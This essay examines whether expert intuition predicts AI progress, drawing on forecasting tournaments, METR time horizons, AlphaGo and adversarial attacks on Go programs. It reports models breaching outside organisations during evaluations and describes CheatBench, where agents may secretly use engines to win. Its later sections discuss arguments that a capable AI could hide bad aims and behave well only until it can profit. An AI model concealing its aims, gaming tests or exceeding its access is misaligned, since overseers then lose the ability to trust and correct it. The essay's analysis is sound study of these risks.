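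The score also depends on some difficult judgments. The survey asked when a task would be "feasible" for a leading lab that chose to attempt it. The experts gave AI an even chance of beating people at the video game Angry Birds within four years, and it still hadn't, perhaps because nobody had tried very hard. The researcher changed two of his verdicts after readers objected, which worsened the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21 and cut their lead over a constant 50% forecast by a third.

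AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. After a quick look at the new answers, the same researcher noticed that experts still thought AI was years away from doing many tasks that he believed it could already do. If he was right, many people who publish on machine learning didn't know what existing models could do. People can evidently be AI researchers without being close to the latest models, and most surveys of "AI experts" record only whether respondents are researchers.

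### Experts against superforecasters and the public

A larger comparison began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters, generalists with very good records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

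| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little progress in AI, but the experts' forecasts were closer. This is the best evidence so far that knowing the field helps with forecasting it. But the climate results suggest another explanation. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. In both fields the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their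 forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. With only six questions, we can't tell whether AI experts had picked up real cues or whether specialists tend to be hopeful about their own subject and AI happened to move fast.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. An educated sample of the public did far worse, at about the third percentile of tournament participants. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so they might do less well on questions about AI alone. Taking the median of many forecasts removed a good deal of individual error, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

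*Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a regular panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. Its experts include economists, policy specialists and industry leaders as well as computer scientists, so many of them don't work on models. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was about five years earlier than the median forecast, but a reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% was about three problems.

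### The end of 2026

The panel's next test used METR's "time horizon". METR records how long skilled people take to do software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours succeeds at about 80% of tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey began, the longest was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median and was only 18 minutes short of the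 experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

A simple rule would have done better if it used the right trend. If the horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is:

*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours at the end of the year, while doubling every four months gives 6.4. Seven months was roughly the average doubling time from 2019 to 2025, and four months is closer to the recent one. The experts' median forecast was also 3.4 hours, but that doesn't show how they arrived at it.

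METR published new measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. That figure isn't tied to 80% reliability, so it doesn't directly settle the panel's question. If the 80% horizon had also doubled every 3.6 months after 8 May, it would have reached about 11 hours by 20 November, three times the experts' median forecast. It would have passed eight hours in October 2026, which the median superforecaster expected in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member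 of the public in 2037.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied less than 20 hours, but she guessed higher because recent progress seemed faster. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

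If the 50% horizon is a working week, or about 40 hours, and it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be a little over 50 hours at the end of the year. Cotra's first forecast would then be less than half the true figure, and her second about double it. METR has changed its tasks since she wrote, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how a forecaster who keeps guessing too low can overcorrect.

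It is unclear whether scoring forecasts makes people better at forecasting. The institute announced in September 2025 that its forecasters had underestimated AI, and its panel seems to have done so again twice since. But a published average is weak feedback, since it doesn't show individual forecasters how wrong they were. Superforecasters may have learned something. In 2022 they expected much less of AI than the experts did, while in 2026 they expected slightly more than the experts on METR's tasks. But the two panels may have had different members, which could explain the shift just as well.

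### What insiders know

People inside AI companies have an advantage that doesn't depend on skill, because they see results first. One participant in the 2022 forecasts skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. He would have got it right, but his answer wouldn't have been evidence of good intuition.

The same advantage may have helped people at AI companies in a more important case, judging how much AI was speeding up their research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI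 in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People at the companies had been saying for some time that progress was faster than it looked from outside.

The insiders seem to have been closer on this question, and outsiders could have paid more attention to them. But insiders' impressions were much less reliable than their data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called these answers very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An outsider who trusted these answers would have been further from METR's estimate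 than Greenblatt was.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which kind of claim they are hearing. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

### Questions that a benchmark doesn't settle

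Benchmark forecasts are easy to score, but people usually want to know what models will do in the world. In November 2026, two writers compared recent progress with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI development. Mowshowitz thought events were several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's performance on real work was falling further behind it. Mowshowitz judged by how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, and Naam by how long a task AI agents could complete inside companies such as OpenAI.

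OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on the company's internal use of agents, supports Naam's point well. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. That is fast progress, but well short of the 80% that Mythos had already reached on METR's three-hour tasks in May. Forecasters who assumed that success on tests would carry over to ordinary work expected too much. Even recent errors about AI have therefore run in both directions, with forecasts of benchmark scores mostly too low, while forecasts of practical usefulness based on those scores may often be too high.

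Some of METR's latest tasks need more judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone could forecast when models will produce useful designs, but whether the forecast proves right will depend on the opinion of METR's staff.

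Questions about the arrival of human-level AI have the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the institute asked its panel whether most of the panel would agree that it exists. Both questions will be settled by the judgment of peers, which is the looser of the two standards of expertise.

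Forecasts of danger are even harder to check. There is no agreed test for whether the next model will be safe to deploy, and a company may fix a problem, hide it or fail to recognise it. If nothing seems to go wrong, the model may have been safe, the safeguards may have worked, or the harm may have gone unnoticed. A forecaster can ask a narrower question, such as whether a company will report within a year that an AI agent broke into another organisation's computers, but the answer depends partly on what the company chooses to report.

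In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy may still be relevant to judging risk, but it doesn't yet give a reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or the reverse.

### How few models there have been

Researchers also have very few cases to learn from. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and had reached GPT-6 Astra by the autumn of 2026. Someone who began working with language models just before GPT-4 has seen three of OpenAI's numbered generations and had only two chances to predict the next from the last. Dozens of smaller releases came in between, but these mostly tested predictions about small changes.

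Suppose a researcher gives a range for each new generation of models that she thinks has an 80% chance of containing the result. If she is well calibrated, there is a 51% chance that her first three ranges will all contain it. If she is badly overconfident and her ranges contain the result only half the time, the chance is still 12.5%. Telling these two researchers apart reasonably well would take about 20 independent forecasts, or 20 years at one generation a year. With a pass mark of 15 out of 20, the calibrated researcher would pass about 80% of the time and the overconfident one about 2%.

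A researcher can ask more questions about each model, but a single advance often changes many of the answers at once, as GPT-4 did for Steinhardt. In mid-2022 the model Minerva raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50%. Anyone who failed to predict that jump would have been wrong about every question that depended on mathematical ability, and would have learned about as much from all those errors as from one.

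## What happened to expert judgement when game programs surpassed people

In early 2016, professional players of the board game Go had to predict how strong AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, would be when it played Lee Sedol of South Korea in March. Lee was one of the strongest players in the game's history. The professionals had seen only one earlier version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five games of a match in October 2015. DeepMind announced that result in January 2016.

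Go and chess are the best-documented cases of experts judging systems that surpassed them, because the experts made public predictions and move-by-move records of their games survive. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. No computer can search all the possible games, and people rely heavily on intuition.

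### The predictions before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol

Most experts expected Lee Sedol to beat DeepMind's program. *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a blogger's collection of forecasts, reports that in nearly all polls on the eve of the match, 75% to 85% of voters picked him. So did Lee Changho and Ke Jie, who both held 9 dan, the highest professional rank. Lee Sedol predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He knew DeepMind would have updated the program, but thought four or five months was too little time for it to catch up with him.

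Experts had already underestimated AlphaGo once. Toby Manning, who refereed its October match against Fan, told Nature that he had expected Fan to win. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* includes his comments and two forecasts for the March match against Lee Sedol. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who had written an unbeatable draughts program, would have bet on Lee Sedol. Hajin Lee, a professional player who had more inside information about AlphaGo, gave each side a 50% chance.

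AlphaGo won 4–1. One match says little about the calibration of someone who gave Lee an 80% chance, since 80% favourites should lose one time in five. Lee's own forecast was more clearly wrong. A player who expects to win at least four games out of five presumably thinks he has about an 80% chance in each. If he had been right, and the games were independent, his chance of winning no more than one would have been:

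0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.7%

### What the games against Fan Hui didn't show

The professionals had studied the October games closely, and Anders Kierulf, an amateur player who writes Go software, drew on their analyses in his pre-match assessment, *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*. He wrote that AlphaGo was very good at looking many moves ahead, but that it sometimes followed standard patterns that didn't suit the position and seemed to undervalue the initiative. Fan had won two unofficial games despite making mistakes that Lee was unlikely to make. One 9-dan professional thought the program struggled when distant parts of the board affected each other. The Go programmer Rémi Coulom explained this by pointing out that AlphaGo's neural network couldn't carry information more than 13 points across the board.

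The experts seem to have judged the October version correctly. According to CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, DeepMind's engineers accepted that it would have lost to Lee. They said the new version was much stronger, but nobody else could test it. Some professionals recognised this problem. Yoo Changhyuk, head coach of the Korean team, said that Lee would easily beat the October version, but that he didn't know how much the program had improved since. Kierulf expected it to be "a different beast" by March, but still predicted that Lee would win the match after losing a game or two.

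The experts were therefore wrong mainly about how fast AlphaGo would improve, and their experience was little help in predicting that. They knew how fast people get better at Go, and no ordinary professional becomes the best in the world in five months, but a program can play itself millions of times in that period. Schaeffer, who guessed that AlphaGo might need another year or two, at least used a precedent from computing. IBM's chess program Deep Blue had begun to beat grandmasters regularly in 1989 but didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. But he had only this one precedent, and Deep Blue learned far less from its own games than AlphaGo did.

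Some of AlphaGo's apparent mistakes may also have been sound moves. It was designed to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by one and a half points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. A human professional who gives away points has usually misjudged something, whereas AlphaGo was often safely ahead when it did so. In the second game against Lee, professional commentators couldn't tell who was leading, and a late move by AlphaGo looked to them like a blunder. It's unclear how many of the errors professionals had found in the October games were of this kind, but giving away points was clearly a less reliable sign of a mistake than it is in human play.

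Kasparov had a similar experience in 1997. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Deep Blue's patient, sophisticated play in their second game astonished him so much that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years. He had noticed that computers did not normally play this way, but he was much worse at explaining why Deep Blue did.

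### How professionals' play changed

According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo put the chance that a human player would make its most famous move against Lee at only 1 in 10,000. Yet people's moves have matched those of such programs far more often since 2017, when similar software became available to the public. Players could study moves afterwards that they could not have predicted.

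To find out whether this improved their judgement, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any person, and looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. The score for a move was:

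Decision quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

The average quality of professionals' moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The gain was about 0.6 percentage points for most moves, which is small for one move but adds up over a game. It was about 1.1 points for the move at which a game first departed from every earlier game on record. Those moves had been 0.6 points worse than other moves at the same stage of the game, and the gap shrank to about 0.1.

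The players don't seem to have simply memorised the program's moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before.

A natural experiment supports the idea that AI caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of AI's effect on elite chess players, describes earlier research on Korean Go players in the army who had no access to the new software. They didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Younger players also gained considerably more than older ones. This fits the Kahneman–Klein account well. Before the software, a professional who lost a game had only other people's opinions to help him work out which of his hundred or so moves was the mistake. With it,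 he could get a score for each move within seconds.

Ke Jie was exaggerating when he said, after losing all three games to a newer version of AlphaGo in 2017, that computers had shown "that humans are completely wrong" about Go. *Matilda* (2026) describes a program that predicts people's moves, and tests how much its predictions improve when it looks ahead to see which moves work. Looking ahead improved its predictions of professionals' moves by 1.8 percentage points in games from 2014–15 and by 2.2 points in games from 2025, a difference well within the margin of error. It barely changed the predictions for amateurs. Professionals were evidently choosing moves that worked when checked this way before they could learn from superhuman programs.

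The change in style was also less dramatic than players said. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that the burst of new openings after AlphaGo was short and modest by historical standards. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on each other in professional games since 1980. This dependence is stronger in modern games, but the rise began after 2008, when weaker programs were improving, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Players' error rates still climb as fights accumulate, so they may have learned to enter complicated positions faster than they learned to handle them.

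### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's concepts

Go players mostly had to work out the programs' knowledge for themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such knowledge directly, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that might represent chess concepts and kept those that seemed both new to people and teachable.

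Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind. Each grandmaster tried puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The concepts had no names or verbal rules, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples, much as a nurse learns to recognise a sick infant. Each saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in total. All four did better on the new puzzles, with reported gains of 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

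Each grandmaster was given only a small number of puzzles. If a third of them came in the final stage, each grandmaster's last score is based on 12 to 16 positions, and a gain of 6 points amounts to one more correct answer. If none of the four had learned anything, and each was as likely to improve as to get worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. No comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing the solutions, so some of the gain could have come from warming up. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move.

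Schut and colleagues call their study preliminary, but it makes it plausible that even the world's best players can learn something from a program's moves that they hadn't found in a lifetime of practice, and can begin learning it within a few dozen examples.

### A weakness that ordinary play had not revealed

While professionals were learning from these programs, they missed a serious flaw in them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes specially trained opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. The same opponents lost to human amateurs. In the most effective attack, KataGo failed to detect that a large group of its stones, joined in a closed loop, was in danger of capture. Human experts learned this attack and used it to beat several other top programs.

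Years of ordinary games hadn't revealed this weakness because good players don't make the moves that expose it, which would lose against a competent person. More ordinary games would therefore have strengthened everyone's confidence in KataGo without testing this part of its play. A professional would also have had good reason to assume that a program this strong could tell when its own stones were about to die, because any strong human can. Vafa and colleagues' participants made the same mistake with language models.

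Go should have been an easy place to repair such a flaw. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, point out that the programs are far better than people on average, that an attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the loop. They tested three repairs:

| Repair | Success against known attacks | Result against a newly trained opponent |
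|---|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added examples of the flaw to its training | Stopped the original opponent completely | Opponent won 56% of games, even with very deep search by KataGo |
| Nine rounds in which the program and its attacker took turns to improve | Lost only a few per cent of games | Opponent won 81% with moderate but still superhuman search |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | Not trained against them | Also lost to attacks using a loop |

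Most of the new attacks varied the loop in ways that people found minor. In one attack of a different kind, a version of KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no reason, and the opponent won 91% of games at a moderate search depth. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs are vulnerable because they learn by playing themselves, and so seldom meet an opponent who thinks differently.

The repaired KataGo programs beat the original attacker every time, but they had learned to handle only the examples they were given, not the idea behind them. Anyone watching those games would have thought the problem was solved, and couldn't have seen that it wasn't until someone built a new attacker.

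### Why games are unusually kind to learners

Few people who work with AI have conditions for learning as good as these Go players had. The rules stayed the same and nobody disputed who had won. Players could return to any position as often as they liked, try another move and see how the program evaluated it. Losing to the program at home had no consequences.

These advantages helped players most in judging which of two moves was better after the program had shown them both. They helped less in predicting who would win in March 2016, because that question came up only once and players couldn't practice against the new version of AlphaGo. By 2017 it was obvious that the program would generally win, but players still couldn't predict how, which some theorists expect with any agent smarter than its observer. Even unlimited practice didn't help players predict where a program would fail if they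 had no reason to set up the positions that would expose its weaknesses.

In 2026, some work in mathematics and software shares the features that made Go easy to learn from:

| Feature | Chess and Go | Formal mathematical proofs | Software | Judgements about a system's aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes | For the programming language, but users' needs change | No |
| Undisputed result | Yes | Yes, for the statement as written | Only for what the tests cover | No |
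| Unlimited replays | Yes | Yes | In a test copy | For behaviour in tests, but not for the situations that matter most |
| No cost to losing | Yes | Almost | If the test copy is properly isolated | No |

Formal proofs come closest to games. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules, so a mathematician can learn that a model's proof is valid without first understanding it. She still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what she meant and whether it was worth proving. If the proof is in ordinary prose, a person has to check it and can miss an error.

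Software tests are weaker, because a program can pass all of them and fail on an input that nobody tried. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on human feedback wrote such programs. Practice can also cause harm, as Anthropic found when its models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Still, a programmer who checks thousands of a model's answers with good tests could develop an intuition for which ones will work, as Go professionals did for moves.

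Checking a system's answers reveals much more about their quality than about the system's aims. AlphaGo's aim was known because its developers had chosen it, and commentators who knew that it aimed only to win, regardless of the margin, could understand why it gave away points. Developers don't specify a language model's aims in this way. They train it to produce answers that score well, and several different aims could lead to the same good answers.

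Even a won game can leave this kind of doubt. In *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents game their tasks, agents have to win favourable chess and Go positions against strong programs. The task is meant to measure the agent's own play, but the instructions don't explicitly forbid help from another program. An agent that found the winning moves itself and one that got them from a chess engine would both record a win. Someone who read the log could probably tell them apart, but couldn't be sure whether the honest agent would have cheated in a harder position, or whether it played fairly only because it expected someone to look.

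## Whether experience with current systems says anything about superhuman ones

Today's Go programs are narrowly superhuman, meaning they beat the best people in one field. A broadly superhuman system would outperform the best people in nearly all cognitive work, including the planning and research that people might use to keep it under control. Nobody has observed such a system, but people who work with language models often cite their experience as a reason to be confident or frightened about what one would be like.

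A person's intuition carries over to a new kind of system only if the cues she relies on still predict outcomes the way they did before. The system can differ in every other way. A nurse who moves to a hospital abroad can still recognise an infected infant, because infection produces the same signs there.

### Cues that become common and cues that change their meaning

How often a cue and an outcome occur together depends on two quantities:

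P(cue and outcome) = P(cue) × P(outcome | cue)

A new generation of models can change how often a cue occurs, P(cue), or how often an outcome follows the cue, P(outcome | cue). A learned intuition becomes wrong only when P(outcome | cue) changes.

Suppose the researcher who liked the new model has learned from many earlier ones that 90% of models that readily admit mistakes behave well with the public, compared with 40% of those that don't. If the share of models that admit mistakes rises from 30% to 90%, the share that behave well rises from 55% to 85%. Her rule is still just as accurate, even though the set of models is very different.

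Now suppose that developers train every model to admit mistakes because users like it. A model then admits mistakes whether or not it will behave well. If 55% of all models still behave well, so do 55% of those that admit mistakes, but she will still expect 90%.

A researcher could find out in an afternoon, just by counting, that a cue had become more common. She would need to see outcomes to learn that it had lost its meaning, and those may take months to arrive. The copyeditor who took o1-Pro's slang as a sign of a human author was misled by a change in meaning and didn't notice.

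Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, describe a similar failure in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A sepsis prediction program from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, a patient without a prescription probably didn't have sepsis, but for a patient still being diagnosed, the lack of a prescription might only mean that nobody had suspected sepsis yet.

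Even a change in frequency can cause trouble if a rare cue becomes common, because nobody has had practice reading it. According to *On the future of language models*, some of what users learn about wording a request concerns how to draw out useful parts of human knowledge, and should carry over to later models. The rest may be tricks that work on only one generation of models. People can't easily tell which lessons will last, because both kinds feel like knowing how to talk to a model.

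### The argument that good behaviour will lose its meaning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, are the best-known sceptics about learning from current systems. They wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and explain this part of their case in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. Applied to intuition, their argument runs roughly as follows:

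1. People acquire skilled intuition about a kind of system only through feedback on such systems, or on others where the same cues have the same meaning.
2. Nobody has observed a broadly superhuman system.
3. A capable system may behave well for as long as it can't profit from behaving otherwise, whatever its aims. Its good behaviour may therefore stop being a sign of good aims once it can profit.
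4. People may be unable to correct their first decisive error about such a system.
5. So experience with current systems doesn't give anyone skilled intuition about whether a superhuman one would be safe, and nobody can safely acquire that intuition by practice.

The lack of observations of superhuman systems doesn't by itself show that experience with current ones is uninformative. Every new model is unobserved until somebody trains it, and people often generalise successfully to things they haven't seen. A commenter on computer scientist Boaz Barak's post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gave the example that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too.

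The third premise matters most because it gives a specific reason to expect a cue's meaning to change. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country. As a test, Bob first serves as mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople can watch him and throw him out. A Bob who wants power and a Bob who would use it well might both govern the town decently while they have no army to command, so the townspeople can't tell which one they have.

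A clean record is evidence that Bob is good only if a bad Bob would sometimes slip. Suppose the two kinds of Bob are equally likely at the start. If the bad one behaves perfectly, 500 good days leave the odds even. If he has a 1% chance of giving himself away each day, he has only about a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 days undetected, so a clean record would be strong evidence that Bob is good. For an AI system, the strength of this evidence depends on whether a system with bad aims would make such slips, and whether it would stop making them before it became dangerous.

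Solving the related problem of evaluation awareness wouldn't solve this one. A system that never recognised a test could still behave well in ordinary use only because it had nothing to gain there by behaving badly.

One remedy would be to make a system believe that it has a real chance to seize power, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this works only on systems that are easy enough to fool, which the dangerous system won't be. Another remedy would be to work out from the system's internal activity what it would do if it had the chance. They accept that a good enough theory of how such minds work might allow this. But nobody could have tested that theory on a mind that really had the opportunity, so they think people would be relying on a theory that was untested in the most important case.

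Yudkowsky and Soares are aware that this sounds unscientific. They answer that sometimes nobody can run a test under the conditions that matter, as with space probes. Engineers do occasionally succeed on the first try, but they need a strong theory to do so, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers lack one.

They also draw an analogy to Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails at speeds close to that of light. Suppose aliens had offered humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery at such a speed, and destruction for failing. Physicists would have had a great deal of evidence for Newton's mechanics and only small anomalies against it, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They would have wrongly felt entitled to go ahead.

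The example does show that a long record of success can end outside the range that produced it. But it also leaves something out, because Newton's errors grow gradually. A spacecraft's true momentum is:

Newton's figure ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *v* is its speed and *c* the speed of light. Newton's figure is about 0.5% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, 13% too low at half and 56% too low at nine tenths. Physicists who could send a series of faster and faster probes would have seen the theory failing well before the delivery. So the analogy supports Yudkowsky and Soares only if AI developers get no such series of warnings, or if the systems hide them. Mercury has no reason to conceal its orbit, but an AI system with bad aims might have a reason to conceal those aims.

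### Predicting success without predicting moves

Yudkowsky has long argued that one can predict that a smarter agent will succeed without being able to predict how. An amateur can't always predict Kasparov's moves, or she could play as well as he did, but she can be nearly certain that he will beat her. Professional Go players were in the same position against AI after 2016. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the idea to superhuman AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think the coming decades are hard to foresee, but that it is easy to predict that people who build such AI will by default lose control of it.

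The chess version of the argument is sound if the observer knows what the player wants. If Kasparov deliberately lost to a child, an observer who assumed he was trying to win would predict the wrong result. Predicting what a superhuman system would achieve likewise requires a separate argument about its aims.

Skill must also affect the result. Even a superhuman system couldn't predict fair coin tosses better than anyone else. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala discusses the view that such limits would leave a superhuman system with little advantage over people. Weather forecasts, for instance, become less accurate further into the future because small measurement errors grow, and forecasting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but sees no reason to think people are already close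 to them.

If Yudkowsky is right, practitioners' best-tested skill would be much less useful with superhuman systems. People who use models every day have mostly had feedback on their predictions of how a model will respond to the next prompt, which is the equivalent of predicting its next move. Expecting in general that a very capable system will get what it aims at takes no experience with models.

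### Byrnes and the wrong kind of machine

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now does safety research at the Astera Institute, has a simpler reason for doubting that experience with language models will help. In early 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he expects the most dangerous systems won't be language models. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating people, while the human brain works by planning and learning from rewards. He also thinks someone will eventually build AI on the brain's principles, and he expects such a system to have quite a different disposition from today's friendly assistants.

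Shapira described how using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was affecting his intuition. He found it hard to resist the feeling that AI would always carry out a task, report back and wait for the next one. He didn't trust this feeling, but he did conclude that it was easier than he had thought to build useful agents that do what people want and then stop. This seems sensible, because the agent's behaviour was evidence for that smaller conclusion but not that AI would always behave this way.

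Byrnes's own view is a forecast, and people's forecasts about AI have a poor record. He told Shapira that he works little on language models, hadn't yet installed a coding agent and would probably have been surprised by what they can now do. The two kinds of AI have also become harder to tell apart, because developers now follow the initial stage of imitation with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards. Byrnes knows this, but still thinks the models' power comes mainly from imitation.

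*On the future of language models* argues that a model that only imitates human writing should improve more slowly once it nears human level, so the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 shouldn't be extended far beyond that point. But the essay allows that further training, or software that lets a model work through a problem in stages, could take it past human level. A system that got there either way might still have much in common with current ones.

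If superintelligence needs a completely different approach, as Byrnes suggests it might, Barak argues that people should expect it later and worry less about the current approach. That may be right, but it doesn't make experience with current models more relevant to superintelligence, because a researcher could be entirely correct that language models are safe and still know nothing about the system that replaces them.

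### The argument from small steps

Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to divide history into before and after superintelligence. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and given somewhat more responsibility. In his view, researchers have to generalise from problems *A*₁ to *A*ₙ to the next problem, *A*ₙ₊₁, and then find out whether they were right. They don't have to generalise directly from today's chatbots to a system that could take over the world.

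In Barak's version of the story there are many Bobs. One does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and perhaps another becomes mayor of a real town. Disaster could come without warning only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects failures that grow in size, and thinks that if there is a catastrophe, it will be because people had many chances to prevent it and missed them all.

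The security breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 fit his expectation that failures would become visible and more serious. It is less certain that people will learn the right lessons from them. One participant in the discussion of Barak's post complained that developers patch individual failures without dealing with the underlying problem, and another warned that researchers who try to drive the failure rate to zero will see any drop as progress. Repaired versions of KataGo still lost to new attacks, which shows that fixing known failures can leave the underlying problem in place.

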